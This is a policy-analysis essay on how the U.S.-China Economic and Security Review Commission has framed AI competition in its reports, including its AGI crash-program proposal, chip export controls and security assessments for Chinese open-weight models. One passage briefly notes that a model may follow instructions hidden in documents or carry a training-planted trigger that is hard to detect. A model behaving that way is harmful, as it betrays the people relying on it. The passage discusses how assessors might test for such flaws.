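# How standing commissions that advise legislatures have shaped views of AI competition and risk

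## What these commissions are and how they produce their advice

A standing advisory commission is a permanent body that a legislature creates by statute to study one subject, report on it regularly and recommend what to do. It cannot make law. Few such commissions have written much about artificial intelligence (AI). The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises the United States Congress, has written the most. The Commission sends Congress a report every year and identifies the ten or so most important recommendations as its "key recommendations". In November 2024, the first of these was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). Definitions of AGI differ, but here it means AI that matches or exceeds people across all or nearly all cognitive tasks.

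The effect of such advice is harder to establish. Legislators can enact it, ignore it, or adopt only its way of talking about AI. That language may matter too, because people who think of AI as a race with China may come to see AI safety (preventing serious harm from AI systems through accident, misuse or loss of human control) as something that slows their side down, or as something that helps it win. Congress influenced how the commissions would discuss AI well before they wrote about it, by deciding who would choose the commissioners and what they should look for.

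### A commission about China

Congress created the Commission on 30 October 2000, in a defense authorization act. It was then debating China's entry into the World Trade Organization and whether to give the country permanent normal trade relations. Mike Kuiken, now the Commission's vice chair, said in a ChinaTalk podcast interview, *The China Commission's Report*, that Congress approved the trade measures but wanted a body to "keep tabs on both China and the executive branch". The new commission took over the staff, papers and leased offices of an older one that had studied the trade deficit. The Commission was first called the U.S.-China Security Review Commission, and Congress added "Economic and" to the name in 2003.

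Its statute, which appears in the U.S. Code's *United States-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, directs it to "monitor, investigate, and report to Congress on the national security implications" of trade and economic ties with China. Since 2014 Congress has also required each annual report to discuss eleven areas:

- China's part in the spread of weapons
- the movement of American production and research to China
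- energy and natural resources
- investment in both directions
- China's military
- its cyber operations
- its public finances and currency
- its foreign relations, including Taiwan
- its compliance with trade and other agreements
- its restrictions on speech
- the safety of products imported from China

None of the eleven mentions AI, so it has to fit under other headings. The most likely is the movement of production and research, where Congress asks whether export controls are adequate. These are government limits on selling certain goods abroad, and in AI they mainly cover advanced chips and the machines that make them. Chips supply compute, the computing power that developers use to train and run AI systems. AI also fits under military matters and cyber matters. It might fit under product safety too, if a Chinese open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run,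 counts as an import.

The Commission has twelve members, who serve renewable terms of about two years. The majority and minority leaders of the Senate, the Speaker of the House and the House minority leader choose three each, though the Senate's president pro tempore formally makes the Senate appointments on the leaders' recommendation. Each party always holds two of these four posts, so the appointments split evenly between the parties. Each commissioner has one vote, and the members elect their own chair and vice chair. Congress requires commissioners to have expertise in national security and U.S.-China relations and to hold security clearances. It also lets the Commission request information directly from the Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency and other agencies.

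The USCC's *Commission Members* page for the 2026 cycle gives a fair idea of whom congressional leaders pick. The chair, Randall Schriver, ran Indo-Pacific policy at the Pentagon. Kuiken spent nearly 23 years in the Senate and now sits on an advisory council of the AI company Anthropic. Others include a former aide to Speaker Nancy Pelosi, a historian of strategy at Johns Hopkins, a former deputy White House chief of staff and the head of a firm that surveys the Chinese economy. Congress asked for China expertise, and none of the ten biographies describes a career in computer science or AI research. The commissioners therefore depend on their witnesses and staff for technical questions about AI.

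In 2024 the Commission employed only 19 people. Its analysts worked in two teams, one for economics and trade and the other for security and foreign affairs.

### From the first hearing to the vote

Work on a report begins with hearings. In 2025 the commissioners held six and heard 50 expert witnesses, according to the USCC's *2025 Executive Summary* (2025); they had heard 59 the year before. A Republican and a Democrat co-chair each hearing. On 30 April 2026, for example, Leland Miller and Chris Slevin co-chaired one on China's data strategy. According to the timetable in NTD's *US–China Economic and Security Review Commission Holds Hearing on Beijing's Data Strategy* (2026), ten minutes of opening remarks came first, then an 85-minute panel on why China collects data, with a trade adviser, a company founder and a researcher from Georgetown University. A second panel, on how China collects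 data, followed before lunch. The Commission publishes a transcript of every hearing.

Besides holding hearings, the commissioners receive briefings, some of them classified, from federal agencies, the military, intelligence officials, foreign governments and outside experts. Material they cannot publish goes into a classified annex. In 2024 they visited Taiwan, Japan and three American military commands. In July 2026 a delegation went to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai on the Commission's first official trip to China since 2019, and AI was on the agenda. But in the USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026), Kuiken regretted that the delegation had failed to get many of the meetings it wanted, including some with leading Chinese technology companies, so much of what the commissioners know about Chinese AI comes to them second-hand.

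The staff write the first draft from this material, and the commissioners revise it in editing sessions. For the 2024 report they set aside up to eight days between June and October. The USCC's *Notice of Open Public Meetings* (2024) announced that the public could attend, as the federal law on advisory committees requires. A year later, the USCC's *Notice of Open Public Meeting* (2025) described only "certain meetings" as open and listed a single day, 9 October. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the staff can resist the commissioners. Miller told ChinaTalk that commissioners "drive the agenda" but that staff commonly object when they think the evidence does not support a claim. Kuiken recalled repeatedly asking, as he read his first draft, where on earth the staff had found the material. Both men have an interest in praising the process, but their account is consistent with a report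 of some 800 pages.

The commissioners then vote on the report. In the letter that opens the USCC's *2025 Annual Report to Congress* (2025), the chair and vice chair reported that all twelve members had approved it, as all twelve had the 2024 report. The text was current to 10 October, the day after the editing session, and the Commission released it on 18 November. Agreement among six Republican and six Democratic appointees is the main reason for legislators to pay attention to the Commission. But the letter describes a vote on the whole report, so a commissioner who disliked one of the 28 recommendations could still have voted yes.

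Commissioners choose the key recommendations in a separate judgment. The USCC's *2024 Report to Congress Executive Summary and Recommendations* (2024) lists the ten of its 32 recommendations that commissioners agreed were most important, with the AGI program first. Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026) reports that the 2026 report has 30 recommendations, ten of them key. Most readers in Congress will presumably read only the key recommendations, so the choice matters more than it may seem.

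### What the mandate settles in advance

The Commission's mandate covers one foreign country, China, and one kind of consequence, the effect on American national security. This partly determines its advice before any witness testifies. Commissioners can conclude that some trade with China does no harm, but they have not been asked whether an AI system built in California might cause a disaster without Chinese involvement, and a chapter on that subject would be hard to fit under any of the eleven areas.

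The wording of topics points the same way. The USCC's *Hearings* page lists a 2019 hearing called "China in Space: A Strategic Competition?" and a 2025 one called "China's Ambitions to Dominate Space", with no question mark. On 27 May 2026, the USCC's *Notice of open public event* (2026) announced a 4 June session on AI called "Silicon to Sovereignty: China's Bid to Control the AI Stack from Wafer to Weights", where the "stack" is everything from chips to finished models. In November, after the commissioners had heard the speakers, the USCC used the same title for the AI chapter of its *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026).

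I would not read too much into event titles, because staff usually know a good deal about a subject before they announce an event on it, and China may well be trying to control the AI stack. The mandate also doesn't rule out cooperation. Congress asked the Commission to consider joint research with China and technological assistance to it on energy, and asked about technical assistance on product safety. It made no comparable request for advanced technology or cyber operations, the areas where AI most naturally falls.

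### Other bodies that advise Congress

Most commissions that Congress creates are temporary. Their members have a short time to produce findings before the commission closes, so they never have to report to the same readers on the same subject a year later. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Commissions*, supporters usually argue that politicians accept bipartisan advice more easily, while critics complain of the expense and think that decision-makers mostly ignore the recommendations.

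A congressional committee consists of sitting members of Congress, who can turn their findings into bills and vote on them. Two days after the Commission's 2026 report, two House chairmen released the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), whose title is more combative than a research office would use.

Congress has research offices with nonpartisan staff. The Congressional Research Service sets out options and arguments and leaves the choice to members. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs and makes recommendations, and Congress requires it to report every year on which ones remain open. The Commission's statute does not require such a report, so anyone who wants to know what became of its advice has to piece the record together.

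### Framing, and one precaution described twice

Framing is presenting a subject so that some of its features, causes and remedies stand out more than others. Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that one side wins by getting there first. A crash program is a state-funded effort to reach one technical goal as fast as possible, with priority over other uses of money, people and materials. The standard example is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Race framing makes a crash program look like the natural response, but someone who believes in the race might prefer export controls, which slow the rival without changing the home side's pace.

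Suppose an American company finishes training a model and then spends three months testing whether it could help an intruder shut down a power grid. One Senate aide writes in a memo that the tests have delayed the country by three months, and that a Chinese laboratory has used the time to close half the gap. Another aide writes that utilities and armies will buy only tested systems, so the testing will win customers whom an untested Chinese model would lose. The first aide treats safety as a constraint, because precautions slow development and so help rivals, while the second treats it as a competitive asset, because safer and better tested systems help a company or country win.

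The two aides disagree about facts, such as the size of the lead, what buyers want and how often untested models fail, but both assume there is a race. A third memo could recommend the tests without mentioning China, on the grounds that a blackout would hurt people. That reason would hold even if China had no AI industry.

### Why influence is hard to prove

Uptake is what others do with a recommendation. They may enact it, introduce it as a bill, carry it out by executive action or just repeat its language. These responses differ greatly in weight.

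Several kinds of evidence bear on how the commissions framed AI and whether others took up their ideas, and each has limits. The reports show how commissioners described AI and when their descriptions changed, but not whom they persuaded. The history of a single recommendation can show where an idea came from. Bills, laws and executive orders give reliable dates but little evidence of motives. Comparing commissions with different mandates helps separate the effect of the mandate from that of the subject. Reactions in China and among AI companies indicate who was paying attention. Surveys and experiments can test whether framing AI as a race changes people's minds, though they usually test ordinary respondents rather than senators. Formal models, which describe mathematically how rivals decide how much care to take, show what follows from their assumptions.

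A report and a law may share a cause. If the Commission recommends a measure in November and Congress passes it the next summer, the commissioners may have persuaded Congress, or the same news, lobbyists and think tanks may have persuaded both. The think tank Silverado had been warning about China's output of older, "foundational" chips since 2023. It testified to the Commission in 2025, and that year's report cited its testimony. On a different subject, Hong Kong Watch's *US-China Economic and Security Review Commission 2025 Annual Report to Congress reflects* (2025) claims that the commissioners' findings reflected the advocacy group's own earlier research. A legislator who acts on either issue could have got the idea from the outside group, from the Commission or from both.

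Kuiken worked for Senator Chuck Schumer on the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidizes American chipmaking, and Schumer later appointed him to the Commission. If the Commission's views on chips resemble that law, part of the reason may be that he helped write it. Speaking to ChinaTalk, Kuiken credited the Commission with the idea for the BIOSECURE Act, a bill aimed at Chinese biotechnology companies that Congress had not yet passed. He said the ideas for several other measures came from either the Commission or members of Congress, so it is unclear how many of them began with the Commission.

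Outsiders can also underestimate the Commission's influence. According to the USCC's *About Us* page, the Commission gives congressional offices confidential technical help with legislation. This help may shape a bill without leaving any public trace. The best evidence available to outsiders is therefore an unusual phrase or legal device that appears in a Commission report and only later in a bill. Agreement on a broad goal, such as staying ahead of China in AI, is much weaker evidence because many people in Washington already held that goal.

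## What the Commission's annual reports say about AI

The Commission's annual reports first covered AI as one of several technologies. The November 2017 report, published a few months after China's government released a national plan for AI, discussed it in a section on China's "pursuit of dominance" in computing, robotics and biotechnology. The 2019 report grouped AI with new materials and new energy technologies, and linked all of them to military-civil fusion, Beijing's policy of moving know-how between companies, universities and the armed forces. Both sections were mainly about Chinese industrial policy, with AI as an example. None of the next four reports had a chapter on AI alone. The 2021 report's section on emerging technology, for instance, covered synthetic biology, new kinds of vehicles, cloud computing and digital currency.

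In 2024 AI moved to the top of the Commission's list of recommendations with the proposed AGI program. The commissioners also suggested that Congress restrict or ban imports of Chinese-controlled humanoid robots. The chapter behind the AGI proposal, the USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), opens by claiming that a country that leads in key technologies, "particularly those with first mover advantages", will shift the balance of power toward itself and profit from its lead far into the century.

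A first-mover advantage is a gain that later arrivals cannot take back. Haste makes sense if AI offers a large one, because a lead of a few months could then decide the competition. If the advantage is small, the country in second place can catch up by copying, and a program built for speed achieves little. The commissioners have since put more weight on chips, factories and data, where a lead builds up slowly.

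### Renting chips instead of selling them

The public recommendations in the 2025 report did not repeat the call for an AGI program. The main AI recommendation concerned chip exports and was sixth of the ten key recommendations on the USCC's *Recommendations* page. The first called for a single agency to handle export controls and sanctions, which the Commerce, Treasury, State and Defense departments now share. The commissioners wanted that agency to have law enforcement powers and real-time intelligence because they thought China was systematically evading the existing controls.

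The chip recommendation in the USCC's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) would move the control of advanced chips "from a 'sell' model to a 'rent' model". The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that licenses sensitive exports, would still prohibit some exports outright. It would set a performance threshold for the chips it did not prohibit, and nobody could ship a chip above that threshold. Customers could use such a chip only through the cloud, paying for access over a network while the chip stayed in a data center run by someone else.

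The Bureau would then write a license exception, a standing permission that would let companies rent these chips to customers in "countries of concern", including China, without applying case by case. In return, the companies would have to check who their customers were and report anyone from such a country who tried to get around the licensing procedure, as well as any approved customer they suspected of military use or espionage. The Bureau would adjust the threshold as chips improved.

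Renting out chips through the cloud is attractive because the supplier keeps control of them. Once a chip has been exported, its maker can do little if the buyer passes it on to an army. A cloud operator still has the chip, sees which account is using it and can end the service. But the operator cannot tell what a customer intends, because a company training a model for a shopping site and a front company training one for a weapons laboratory run much the same kind of computation. The scheme therefore depends on identity checks, which a determined buyer can defeat with a shell company.

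Renting would also still let Chinese developers train a leading model on American chips, as long as they paid and did not work with the army, so the scheme would do little to address worries about Chinese AI progress as such. The proposal is loosely worded, too. The commissioners wrote that chips above the threshold should "be accessible exclusively via the cloud", and did not limit this to customers from countries of concern, so taken literally it would also stop a British university from buying one.

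The same recommendation would have the Bureau require tracking technology for export-controlled chips to detect diversion, meaning resale or smuggling to a place where the seller could not legally have sent them. The commissioners did not specify a method. A chip could, for example, answer signals from servers at known locations. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay puts an upper limit on the chip's distance from each server. This could expose a chip sold to Malaysia and moved to Shenzhen, but not an engineer in Shenzhen who logs in to a chip that is still in Malaysia. Only customer checks like those the rental scheme requires could detect that remote use.

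Other parts of the recommendation are stricter. Officials judge some applications to export to China under a "presumption of denial", which an applicant can in principle overcome. The commissioners wanted a "policy of denial". Under that policy, according to Breaking Defense's *Congress should establish, fund new quantum tech initiative to beat China* (2025), the government would bar exports it deemed potentially harmful. The commissioners also asked for an intelligence unit inside the Bureau and rewards for whistleblowers. The full recommendation would make it harder for China to own American chips but give it a supervised way to use them.

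The Commerce Department has since taken a different approach to remote use, issuing a rule on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese AI firms from using advanced American chips from abroad. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), committee chairman John Moolenaar said the rule would help protect "America's lead in the AI race".

### A classified recommendation

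The public text of the second key recommendation of 2025 is a single sentence that refers readers to a classified annex for a recommendation and discussion "relating to U.S.-China advanced technology competition". The recommendation comes from the chapter on manufacturing and innovation, as do those on chips, quantum computing, biotechnology and robots. It may well concern AI, but it could as easily concern something else in that chapter.

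Keeping advice secret makes it harder for the Commission to persuade, which is its only power. Members of Congress can read the annex but cannot quote it in a debate, and journalists and outside experts cannot test its reasoning. Because the annex is secret, any count of the Commission's advice on AI may also miss one of the items the commissioners thought most important.

### A race to a date: "Quantum First"

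In 2025 the commissioners again proposed a crash program, this time for quantum computing, and asked Congress to adopt "Quantum First" by 2030 as a national goal. Quantum computers use the physics of very small things to do certain calculations that ordinary computers cannot finish in a reasonable time. The goal is to do such calculations in cryptography, drug discovery and materials science. Congress would fund research, specialized laboratories, a new institute for quantum software, and fellowships and exchanges with allies to train the workforce.

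In explaining its recommendation, the USCC linked quantum technology to AI. "Whoever leads in quantum (and artificial intelligence)", the commissioners wrote, will control the encryption of the digital economy and gain a lasting edge in intelligence and targeting. They warned of "irreversible strategic consequences" from a first-mover advantage. The same idea appears in the 2024 chapter, but it is easier to defend for quantum technology. Much of the world's secure communication relies on public-key cryptography, and the first state to build a machine that breaks it could read other states' secrets until they changed their methods.

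The evidence about China is weaker. The commissioners wrote that, for the purposes of the recommendation, "the Commission presumes that China is actively racing" to build a code-breaking machine and is probably hiding how far its best work has advanced. They did not report finding a secret Chinese project. The presumption of secrecy is hard to refute because a well-hidden program would leave no evidence. It may still be sensible planning, since a government that waits for proof may act too late. But Congress would be starting a race partly on an unproven assumption about what China is doing.

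Unlike a pure sprint to build a quantum computer, Quantum First would also fund post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption that such a computer should not be able to break. A comparable AI program would fund work on controlling advanced systems as well as building them.

The commissioners also proposed a deadline for biotechnology: they wanted Congress to make it a national objective to turn biology into a general-purpose technology "before the end of the decade". In the chapter behind these proposals, the USCC's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), they credited planning, massive state funding and flexible execution with helping China get past earlier failures of industrial policy. They recommended a good deal of state direction for the United States too.

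### Robots, drones and slow approvals

The 2025 recommendation that deals most directly with AI, which is not among the ten key ones, would have the President set up a task force on autonomous systems under the national security advisor. The Commission calls these systems, which include humanoid robots, industrial automation and drones, "the physical embodiment of artificial intelligence". Within 180 days the task force would give Congress plans for ten departments. The Pentagon would quickly prototype and deploy autonomous systems for combat as well as logistics. The Commerce Department would investigate whether China sells robots below a fair price and widen export controls on advanced autonomous technology. The Homeland Security Department would look for weaknesses that Chinese-made systems bring into critical infrastructure and set mandatory cybersecurity standards. Another group of departments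 would speed up regulatory approval of autonomous vehicles, farm machines and medical robots.

The commissioners treated approval procedures, which exist largely to find out whether a machine will hurt someone, as a source of delay. They wrote that the United States remained "mired in pilot programs and bureaucratic delays" while China deployed at scale, and that without decisive action the United States would give up an advantage that "may prove impossible to recover". This comes close to treating safety as a constraint, although the commissioners did not propose dropping any particular test. Approval can also be sped up by adding examiners. They asked for closer scrutiny of Chinese machines inside American infrastructure.

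The commissioners also recommended a government-owned, contractor-run factory for drones, loitering munitions (weapons that circle until they find a target) and unmanned boats. It would favor systems that troops could use within 12 to 24 months, and improve each generation with experience from the field "rather than deferring capability in pursuit of flawless specifications". Many engineers would agree that early field use teaches more than long planning, and a flaw in a cheap drone often means losing only the drone. The argument for early use gets weaker as a system becomes more autonomous and its mistakes more serious.

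One line in the 2025 recommendations would have the State Department lead allied coordination on arms control for autonomous weapons. Such an agreement could restrain American weapons as well as Chinese ones, a possibility that no other public recommendation on AI in 2025 raises. The proposal is a minor part of the text and shares a clause with one to counter Chinese robot exports to developing countries.

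### Data and the AI stack in 2026

The Commission released its 2026 report, which has ten chapters, on 18 November. Radio Free Asia observed that the report's special studies shift from manufacturing, energy and space to data, AI, India and the seabed. Two chapters deal with what an AI industry needs. The chapter on data is titled "Collect, Steal, Buy, Fuse, Monetize", and its subtitle describes China turning data into "assets and ammunition". The Commission lists the chapter on the AI stack as "Part One", so the commissioners evidently plan to return to the subject.

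The USCC's *Taking a Bigger Byte* (2026) described the April hearing on data as being about China's "strategy for data dominance". In June the Commission published a glossary of AI terms for Congress. "Clear, common language is the foundation for sound policy," said Schriver, the chair, in the USCC's *A Plain-English Guide to the AI Tech Stack* (2026). That announcement gives chiplets, diffusion, data curation and open versus closed models as examples of terms at the center of policy choices. These terms help a reader follow an argument about who is ahead, but someone worried about accidents would have chosen others, such as evaluation or loss of control.

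The commissioners proposed a "U.S. data initiative" to coordinate how the federal government manages data and identifies it as an asset. They also wanted a national rule requiring companies to get people's active consent before using their personal data. Data brokers, companies that trade in personal information, would need consumers' consent to sell or share it. Even with consent, they could not transfer sensitive data to anyone under the jurisdiction of China or another foreign adversary. Most of these proposals would govern how American companies deal with Americans, so the commissioners are evidently willing to regulate at home when they see a link to China.

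The chapter on Hong Kong discusses funding for Chinese AI. The commissioners described the city as a channel through which mainland technology companies reach international capital. By their count, mainland-controlled companies made up 96 percent of the city's new stock listings in the first half of 2026.

The chapter on chips and models also covers military uses of AI. AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026) led with the finding that China's armed forces still want American processors because Chinese ones lag behind. The armed forces want them for what Chinese strategists call "intelligentized warfare", the use of AI in weapons, command, targeting and supply. The Taiwanese news site Newtalk described procurement records from 2019 to 2025 in which military-linked buyers sought four models of high-end Nvidia chip for uses that included cybersecurity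 and simulating nuclear weapons. The requests alone do not prove that the chips were delivered, though a university under American sanctions did obtain some.

According to Radio Free Asia, the commissioners responded by proposing to amend the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 so that a company selling advanced AI chips to China would have to certify that the sale does not crowd out American needs. The certificate would cover three scarce inputs: advanced wafers (the silicon discs on which factories print the finest circuits), high-bandwidth memory (which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly), and advanced packaging (the step that joins processor and memory into one unit).

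Export controls normally depend on what a buyer might do with a product, but this condition would block a sale even to a harmless Chinese company if an American customer were waiting for the same memory. It would also be hard to check, because the seller, who profits from the deal, would have to show what would have happened to a wafer if it had not gone into a chip for China. The trade may have already ended. Stan (2026), in *US commission says China's military is seeking Nvidia's most advanced chips*, reported that Nvidia's interim chief executive announced that week that the company had stopped shipping its licensed data center chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion of them there in the third quarter.

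### Tests for Chinese models

The 2026 proposal closest to AI safety is about Chinese open-weight models. The commissioners judged that using these models in the United States may bring data and cybersecurity risks. They proposed requiring a model to pass an independent security assessment and receive a time-limited authorization for designated uses, including critical infrastructure, national security and sensitive personal data. They also wanted fuller disclosure of where a model comes from.

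An outside assessor has less reason than a vendor or a customer to overlook a problem. An expiry date forces a reassessment. The weights of a downloaded model do not change by themselves, but attackers learn new techniques and users apply the model to new tasks. Disclosure of a model's origins matters because a company can download a Chinese model, train it further on its own data and sell the result under an American name.

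In *Two Loops*, Ngor Luong (2026), a policy analyst on the Commission's staff, reports that developers have built more than 100,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, a website where they share such work. Some Chinese models also derive from American ones, including some of DeepSeek's smaller models, which are based on Meta's Llama. Congress would have to decide how much of a model must derive from Chinese models for it to count as Chinese.

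The risks also depend on how people use a model. Someone who types patient records into a Chinese company's app sends them to that company, whereas a hospital that downloads the weights can run the model on its own machines without sending the records to anyone. Even then, the model might write insecure code, follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document, or behave badly when its input contains a trigger that its developer planted in training. Assessors can test for the first two fairly well, but a planted trigger is much harder to find because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears.

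None of the AI recommendations that Radio Free Asia describes applies such an assessment to American models. Outside the Commission, Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026) had proposed testing every model, including American ones, before and after release for risks of cyberattack, biological weapons and loss of human control, and letting Chinese models into the market if they pass. The article responded to Kimi K3, a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 16 July. K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a much lower price than comparable models. In August, CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) also called for a policy on Chinese models and cited K3's lack of guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse dangerous requests.

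The US government runs a voluntary safety review for new AI models, but it apparently excludes open-weight models, both American and Chinese, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026). If Congress enacted the Commission's proposal and nothing else changed, a hospital would need an independent assessment and a current authorization to run a Chinese open-weight model on patient records, but not to run an American one.

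There is some reason to treat Chinese models differently. China's government can order Chinese companies to cooperate with its intelligence services, and American courts have little power over those companies, so a planted trigger is a more plausible worry in a Chinese model. But insecure code and hidden instructions can occur in models from any country, and a test that finds them in one model would find them in another. The commissioners have therefore proposed a test that is useful for any model, but their reason for it applies to only some of the problems it can detect. Members of Congress who want every model tested could adopt the procedure without limiting it to Chinese models. Others could see it as a measure against foreign products and conclude that American models don't need the test.

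### Counting the recommendations

The table sorts the Commission's AI recommendations since 2024 by whether they would build capability at home, deny it to China, or protect Americans from Chinese products and attacks. The last column lists any accident, loss of control, misuse or test mentioned in each recommendation, and whose systems it concerns.

| Report | Recommendation | Type | Danger or test, and in whose systems |
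|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Crash program to reach AGI | Build | None |
| 2024 | Restrict or ban Chinese-controlled humanoid robots | Protect | National security risk from Chinese products |
| 2025 | Track advanced chips, rent them out, tighten licensing | Deny | Military use or espionage by customers from China and similar countries |
| 2025 | "Quantum First" by 2030 | Build | Code-breaking by a rival's quantum computer |
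| 2025 | Task force on autonomous systems | Build, deny, protect | Weaknesses in Chinese-made systems; arms control for autonomous weapons |
| 2025 | Finance for strategic supply chains, including AI | Build | None |
| 2025 | AI to find and patch weaknesses in the power grid | Protect | Chinese cyberattacks on the American grid |
| 2026 | Assessment and expiring authorization of open-weight models | Protect | Data and cybersecurity risks in Chinese models |
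| 2026 | Certificate that chip exports do not crowd out American needs | Deny | None |

The 2025 count includes the five public recommendations whose text contains the words "artificial intelligence", though three mention it only in passing. The 2024 rows come from that year's key recommendations. The 2026 rows come from Radio Free Asia's summary of the 30 recommendations, so they may miss one that mentions AI only briefly. A recommendation that does several things counts under each type, so the nine recommendations produce four entries for building, three for denying and four for protecting. The numbers are small, and a looser counting rule would change them by adding the drone factory recommendation, which concerns autonomous machines but never uses the words "artificial intelligence".

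The rule affects the last column less. When a recommendation mentions a danger, the source is nearly always a Chinese product, a Chinese attacker or a foreign customer. None of the nine mentions a danger from an American AI system that fails by accident or escapes its operators' control, and the word "safety" does not appear in any of the five from 2025. The mandate explains much of this, since Congress asked the commissioners about China. The table also leaves out the chapters around the recommendations, which discuss much more. But legislators act on the recommendations, and a senator who relied only on them for advice on AI would have several reasons to inspect Chinese systems and hardly any to inspect American ones.

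### Two accounts of what chip controls achieve

The three types of recommendation are based on the assumption that Washington knows which advantages matter. Within eight months in 2026, the Commission published two texts that differ on this. The first was Luong's *Two Loops*, a staff working paper dated 23 March. It does not carry the same authority as an annual report, which goes to the commissioners for a vote.

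Luong starts from the premise that the United States and China are "locked in a contest" over AI that will shape the balance of power for decades. But she describes two ideas of how to win it. American companies have bet on ever larger models and the hardware to train them, while China has bet on "ubiquitous adoption and iteration" by releasing models openly, charging little for them and using them everywhere. She leaves open whether China chose this strategy or fell back on it because it lacked chips.

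Her title refers to two ways that using a technology improves it. In the digital loop, developers around the world adopt a cheap open model, build on it and publish their improvements, which attracts more users. In the physical loop, factories, warehouses and robots run on AI and generate data about real work, which developers use to train better models for the same kind of work. Beijing helps by treating data as a formal factor of production, like land or labor, and by letting companies count it as an asset on their balance sheets. Export controls act mainly on the digital loop, because they restrict the chips that developers need to train leading models. They have little effect on a factory that already runs a good-enough model and collects data every day. Luong concludes that controls could limit training compute and still fail to stop China from gaining an advantage in AI.

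She gives figures for both countries. In 2025 the American company xAI used about 33 times as much computation to train Grok 4 as Alibaba used for Qwen3-Max. Four American technology giants spent at least $350 billion on AI infrastructure that year, against less than $40 billion for China's main cloud companies, although another estimate puts Chinese spending at up to $98 billion. Yet in January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on a widely used index of benchmarks, at about a quarter of the price. According to The News' *China's open source dominance threatens US AI lead*, Kuiken, the vice chair, told Reuters that there was "a bit of a deployment gap" between the two countries in embodied AI, meaning robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and that the gap was starting to compound.

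In its November annual report, the Commission emphasized that Chinese companies still trail in advanced chipmaking, memory, chipmaking tools and the software that most AI developers use with Nvidia's processors. Stan quotes the commissioners' conclusion that this leaves China with a large shortfall in compute, "largely due to U.S. export controls". They also found that Chinese firms narrow the shortfall by remotely using Nvidia chips in data centers in places such as Malaysia.

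The commissioners and Luong can both be right, because the commissioners' claim is about how much compute China has and Luong's is about how much compute affects who leads in AI. A legislator needs to know the answer to Luong's question before drawing a conclusion from the commissioners' finding. If the country that trains the strongest model leads, the controls are working and Congress should close the remaining loopholes. If the country that puts AI into the most factories leads, the controls hold China back in a part of the contest that matters less every year.

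The evidence since March gives some support to both accounts. Kimi K3's scores support Luong's, because they suggest that a large gap in compute leads to only a modest gap in what models can do. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, up from one trillion in Moonshot's previous generation, so a leading Chinese laboratory evidently still thinks larger models are worth building. That counts against her claim that scaling had hit diminishing returns. The military's interest in Nvidia chips also suggests that compute still matters. Cheap models still need chips to run on, and if every factory in China uses AI all day, total demand for compute may rise even though each task needs less of it.

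The commissioners' word "largely" is also open to some doubt. Chinese companies spend far less than American ones on data centers, partly because controls prevent them from buying restricted chips. Luong gives another cause, which is that Chinese customers are less willing to pay for software, making a huge investment harder to recover. How much of the gap would remain without controls depends on the size of that effect, which a comparison of the two countries' chips cannot measure.

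Luong's account also strengthens the case that safety can be a competitive advantage. Customers matter more in a contest over adoption than in a race to train the strongest model, so a reputation for well-tested products would be worth more, especially against cheap models without guardrails. That reputation would help only if buyers were willing to pay for safety, and the popularity of low-priced Chinese models suggests that many so far are not.

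## The 2024 call for a Manhattan Project for AGI

The recommendation that brought the Commission to the attention of people who work on AI takes up less than a page. On 19 November 2024, the commissioners asked Congress to "establish and fund" a program like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. They defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that also "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". In three of the other nine key recommendations in the USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), they asked Congress only to "consider legislation".

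The commission recommended two measures. Congress would give the executive branch broad authority to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies, and would fund those contracts. Federal agencies mostly rely on annual funding from Congress, while a company borrowing billions for a data center wants a customer that can commit for several years. Congress would also direct the secretary of defense to give "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem" a DX rating, the highest priority the government can put on an order.

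The commissioners set no budget or deadline, chose no agency to run the program and did not specify whether the government or the companies would own the finished system. They also attached no conditions about testing it, protecting it from theft or keeping it under control. When Axios (2025) asked what the project would involve, Kuiken said that it had to work through contracts with AI companies and that the commissioners had "sort of left that to the executive branch".

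### What a DX rating would change

DX ratings belong to the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department rules under the Defense Production Act of 1950. A government buyer can mark an order "DO" or "DX". A company generally has to accept a marked order if it can meet the delivery date, and has to fill it ahead of unmarked orders, including ones it accepted earlier. DX orders go ahead of DO orders. The company passes the rating down its supply chain, so a contractor with a DX order for a truck places DX orders for the steel and the tires. The law protects the supplier from damages if a delayed customer sues.

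Ordinary weapons contracts usually carry a DO rating. The Pentagon keeps DX for a small number of programs that the secretary or deputy secretary has approved, such as the Columbia-class nuclear missile submarine and, in 2007, the mine-resistant trucks it was rushing to Iraq.

A DX rating would have required Nvidia and AMD, as American companies, to fill the program's orders for AI chips before those of cloud companies, universities and startups. But they only design the chips. In 2024 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) made nearly all the advanced ones, as the USCC pointed out in the chapter behind the recommendation. American priority rules do not bind a factory in Taiwan, so the rating could have given the program first claim on Nvidia's chips without increasing the supply.

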